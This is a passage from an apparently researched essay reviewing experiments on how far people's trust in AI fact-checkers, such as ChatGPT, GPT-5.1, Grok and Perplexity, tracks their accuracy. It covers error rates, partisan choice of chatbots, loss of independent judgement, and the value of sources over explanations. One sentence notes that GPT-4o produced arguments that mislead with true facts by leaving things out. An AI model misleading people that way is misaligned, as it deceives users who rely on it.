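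The contrast may arise because an argument gives readers reasons to judge, while a headline gives them little besides its plausibility and source. The word "expert" could also have offset some doubt. However, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, describes an experiment in which people found the same arguments clearly less persuasive when the label named an AI as the author instead of a human. Either way, a label that applies to everything from careful summaries to invented stories can't help readers trust the summaries more than the inventions.

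### Following a wrong fact-check

Many people now ask an AI whether something is true. Their trust matches its accuracy if they accept its right answers more readily than its wrong ones. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, ran an early test with ChatGPT 3.5, a model now long out of date. The 2,159 American participants saw 40 political headlines, half of them true.

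ChatGPT labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines false. Of the 20 true headlines, it labelled only 3 true, 4 false and 13 uncertain. Seeing these verdicts did not significantly change people's discernment, while fact-checks by humans improved it by 18 percentage points. People became 13 points less likely to believe the true headlines that ChatGPT had labelled false, and 9 points more likely to believe the false headlines it had labelled uncertain.

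That second effect is more reasonable than it looks, because 13 of the 15 headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about were true. Its uncertainty was therefore fairly good evidence that a headline was true, but readers had no way of knowing this. To interpret a verdict correctly, they would have needed to know how often ChatGPT gave it to true headlines and how often to false ones.

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) used the much newer GPT-5.1 with web search. The chatbot judged 80% to 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the experiment, the news sources it could use and whether the headlines were true. Across two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in each headline from 1 to 5, discussed it with the chatbot and rated their trust again. The table shows the average change.

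| Headline and verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, chatbot says true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, chatbot says false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, chatbot says false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, chatbot says true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Participants resisted some of the chatbot's mistakes. A verdict of "true" raised trust in false headlines by less than half as much as in true ones. But a verdict of "false" reduced trust in true headlines at least as much as in false ones, perhaps partly because people had less trust in the false ones to lose. People who followed the chatbot mostly became more accurate because it was usually right, but they relied on it about as much when it wrongly told them to disbelieve a headline as when it was correct to do so.

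Using AI can also make people surer of an answer without good reason. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises three experiments by Shaw and Nave, in which 1,372 people could consult an AI while solving reasoning problems. Accurate advice made people more accurate, and faulty advice made them less accurate than people who had no AI. Consulting the AI raised their confidence even when it led them to the wrong answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice makes people less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice is wrong and they are rewarded for accuracy.

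### Asking Grok, and choosing a side

Users of X can reply to a post and ask the chatbot Grok whether it is true. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted more than 1.5 million English-language posts asking Grok or a rival, Perplexity, for a fact-check between February and September 2025. The users who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans, while those who asked Perplexity were much more likely to be Democrats.

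Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, examined what people were asking about in a sample of 47,899 requests from early 2026. Of the posts that Grok called either true or false, it judged 51.4% true. If Grok was roughly right, a post that someone doubts enough to ask about is about as likely to be true as false. Some requests only mocked the post's writer, but excluding them made little difference.

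It is hard to say how often Grok is right, because fact-checkers often disagree with each other. Wack and Warren cite newer figures from Renault and colleagues, in which Grok's verdicts on 188 posts matched a professional fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, while two fact-checkers matched each other only 59.3% of the time. Many posts mix fact with opinion or exaggeration, so a chatbot that disagrees with one expert isn't necessarily wrong.

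People also tend to pick a chatbot that shares their politics. He and colleagues built one chatbot that relied on left-leaning news outlets and another that relied on right-leaning ones. In the second experiment, participants could choose between them, and 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives the right-leaning one. In the first experiment, everyone had to use both, and the chatbot's politics made little difference to whom people believed. People's trust in a true headline rose somewhat less when the headline favoured the opposing side and that side's chatbot vouched for it, but there was no such effect for false headlines.

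The name of a real product may matter more. *@Grok Is This True?* reports a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans in which AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional ones do in other studies. But Democrats and Republicans responded differently when they knew the fact-check came from Grok, while naming Perplexity had no such effect. Still, partisans don't necessarily reject AI when it contradicts their own side. The LSE USAPP blog (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,450 Republicans saw posts endorsing statements by Donald Trump, most of which were false. The fact-checks were effective, especially those from AI.

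Politicians can weaken this influence by calling a chatbot biased. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested such attacks on 2,144 Americans who held a mistaken belief about economics, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, tried to persuade them of the view most academic economists hold. Some participants first read that its training data favoured the other party and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's politicians.

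This message reduced the effect of the conversation by 28%. Among people who did not read it, 34% completely abandoned their mistaken belief, compared with 22% of those who did. The reduction appeared among both Democrats and Republicans. People who had read the message also wrote more and argued more with ChatGPT, which the researchers took as a sign of motivated reasoning.

But a Bayesian who thought a source was biased would also give its arguments less weight. The message worked even when the mistaken belief didn't match the position of the person's party, as with Republicans who supported rent control. They had no party position to protect, so a general loss of trust in the source explains that result better than selective disbelief. Either way, the doubt made people less accurate, because ChatGPT's reliability hadn't changed.

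### Judging the news without AI afterwards

Even a reliable AI could leave people worse off if they stop practising their own judgement. In *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) asked 80 people to judge whether news pictures and their captions were real. Talking with an AI raised their accuracy from about 60% to 90%. When they judged new items alone, their accuracy fell back to 60%, so the conversations had not taught them to judge for themselves.

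The same researchers then followed 67 people for a month in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025). In three sessions two weeks apart, participants judged four items alone, discussed them with an AI and then judged new ones without it. The AI improved their accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they used it, but their accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. The only clear decline was in spotting fakes. Participants recognised real news as well as before, so they had become more inclined to believe what they saw and less able to tell real from fake.

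This could mean that the AI had made them dependent, but the study had no group that did the same tasks without AI. Participants may have got bored, and the new items came at the end of a session of about 40 minutes. Their accuracy at the beginning of each session fell by less, 6.8 points, which could have been chance. The smaller drop suggests that they partly recovered between sessions. The evidence that people failed to improve is stronger than the evidence that the AI harmed their judgement.

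The researchers had also removed every item that the AI misjudged in earlier testing. Participants therefore used an assistant that told them the answer and was nearly always right, so they had little reason to question it and no chance to learn when they should. By contrast, people learned what to look for from the illustrated tips that Geissler and colleagues tested, and in one experiment the tips still helped two weeks later.

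Trials in mathematics suggest that the kind of help AI gives affects how much students learn. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they gained from them. By contrast, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial with 165 pupils in five British schools, where human tutors checked every message an AI tutor drafted. Pupils who had this help solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, while those who had only human tutors solved 60.7%. A news assistant that guided people through checking a story might also teach them something, but a trial in supervised maths lessons can't show that it would.

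### What would help trust follow accuracy

Sources give people a way to check an AI's answer, whereas an explanation may only make the answer more convincing. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, right or wrong. Sources made them rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contained a visible inconsistency. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found a similar problem with explanations when people had to verify an AI's answers about a document. Explanations and relevant passages from the document were both faster to use than the whole document, but explanations made people miss more wrong answers.

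AI explanations aren't always harmful. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI fact-checking with 208 people, explanations didn't make participants rely too much on the AI. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which summarises the results, adds that participants often used the underlying evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations.

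These aids work only if people have sources and open them. Wack and Warren found that 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence. *Show me the evidence* cites research in which few people opened the sources they had. Checking each claim also won't expose an argument that misleads with true facts, as GPT-4o's did under the accuracy instruction, because the reader needs to know what the AI left out.

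An error rate would tell people how much weight to give an AI's verdict they can't check, but how often a verdict of "false" is wrong depends on how many of the headlines being judged are false. ChatGPT 3.5 called 90% of false headlines false, along with 20% of true ones. If half of all headlines are false, a "false" verdict from such a model is right 82% of the time. If only 5% are false, it is right just 19% of the time, because there are many more true headlines to misjudge. The posts people ask Grok about seem closer to the first case, and ordinary news closer to the second.

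Error rates also vary with the subject and change as models improve. In 2026 the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact began putting claims it was investigating to Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. It found several errors, including a model's classification of AI-generated political banners as real, and concluded that the models were especially unreliable on breaking news. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes models that did poorly at distinguishing degrees of accuracy, but did better when given evidence that people had selected. In the fact-checking experiments by DeVerna and He and their colleagues, participants saw the AI's verdicts but no record of how often it had been right, so the experiments can't show whether people would use such a record sensibly.

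Corrections have done better in tests, at least when they come quickly and deal with each false claim. In the conspiracy experiments, the second conversation, which corrected the first, more than reversed its effect. But participants rated their trust in AI before the correction, so it isn't known whether finding out that an AI had misled them made them trust it less. Ideally, they would trust that AI less without becoming equally suspicious of every other AI.

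People could also ask a second AI. If two chatbots are each right 80% of the time about whether posts are true or false, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will be right 94% of the time when they agree. If they make the same mistakes because they rely on the same web pages, they will still be right only 80% of the time when they agree. In a check by Wack and Warren, Perplexity agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones, leaving out posts that Perplexity couldn't judge, but these rates don't show how independent the two are.

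None of these experiments tested whether people judge better with two independent answers to the same question. In the study by He and colleagues, participants used two chatbots, but for different headlines. In the conspiracy experiments, the second opinion came from another copy of GPT-4o, which was prompted to correct the first.

Volunteers on X already offer second opinions by writing and rating Community Notes, but people may be using these less because of Grok. Indicator describes research by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who projected how active the programme would have been without the chatbot. In the three months after Grok's launch, volunteers wrote and rated fewer notes than projected, and users requested fewer. Something else could have caused the shortfall, since the research relied on a projection rather than an experiment. Community Notes also can't confirm that a doubted post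 is true, because X displays only notes that call a post misleading.
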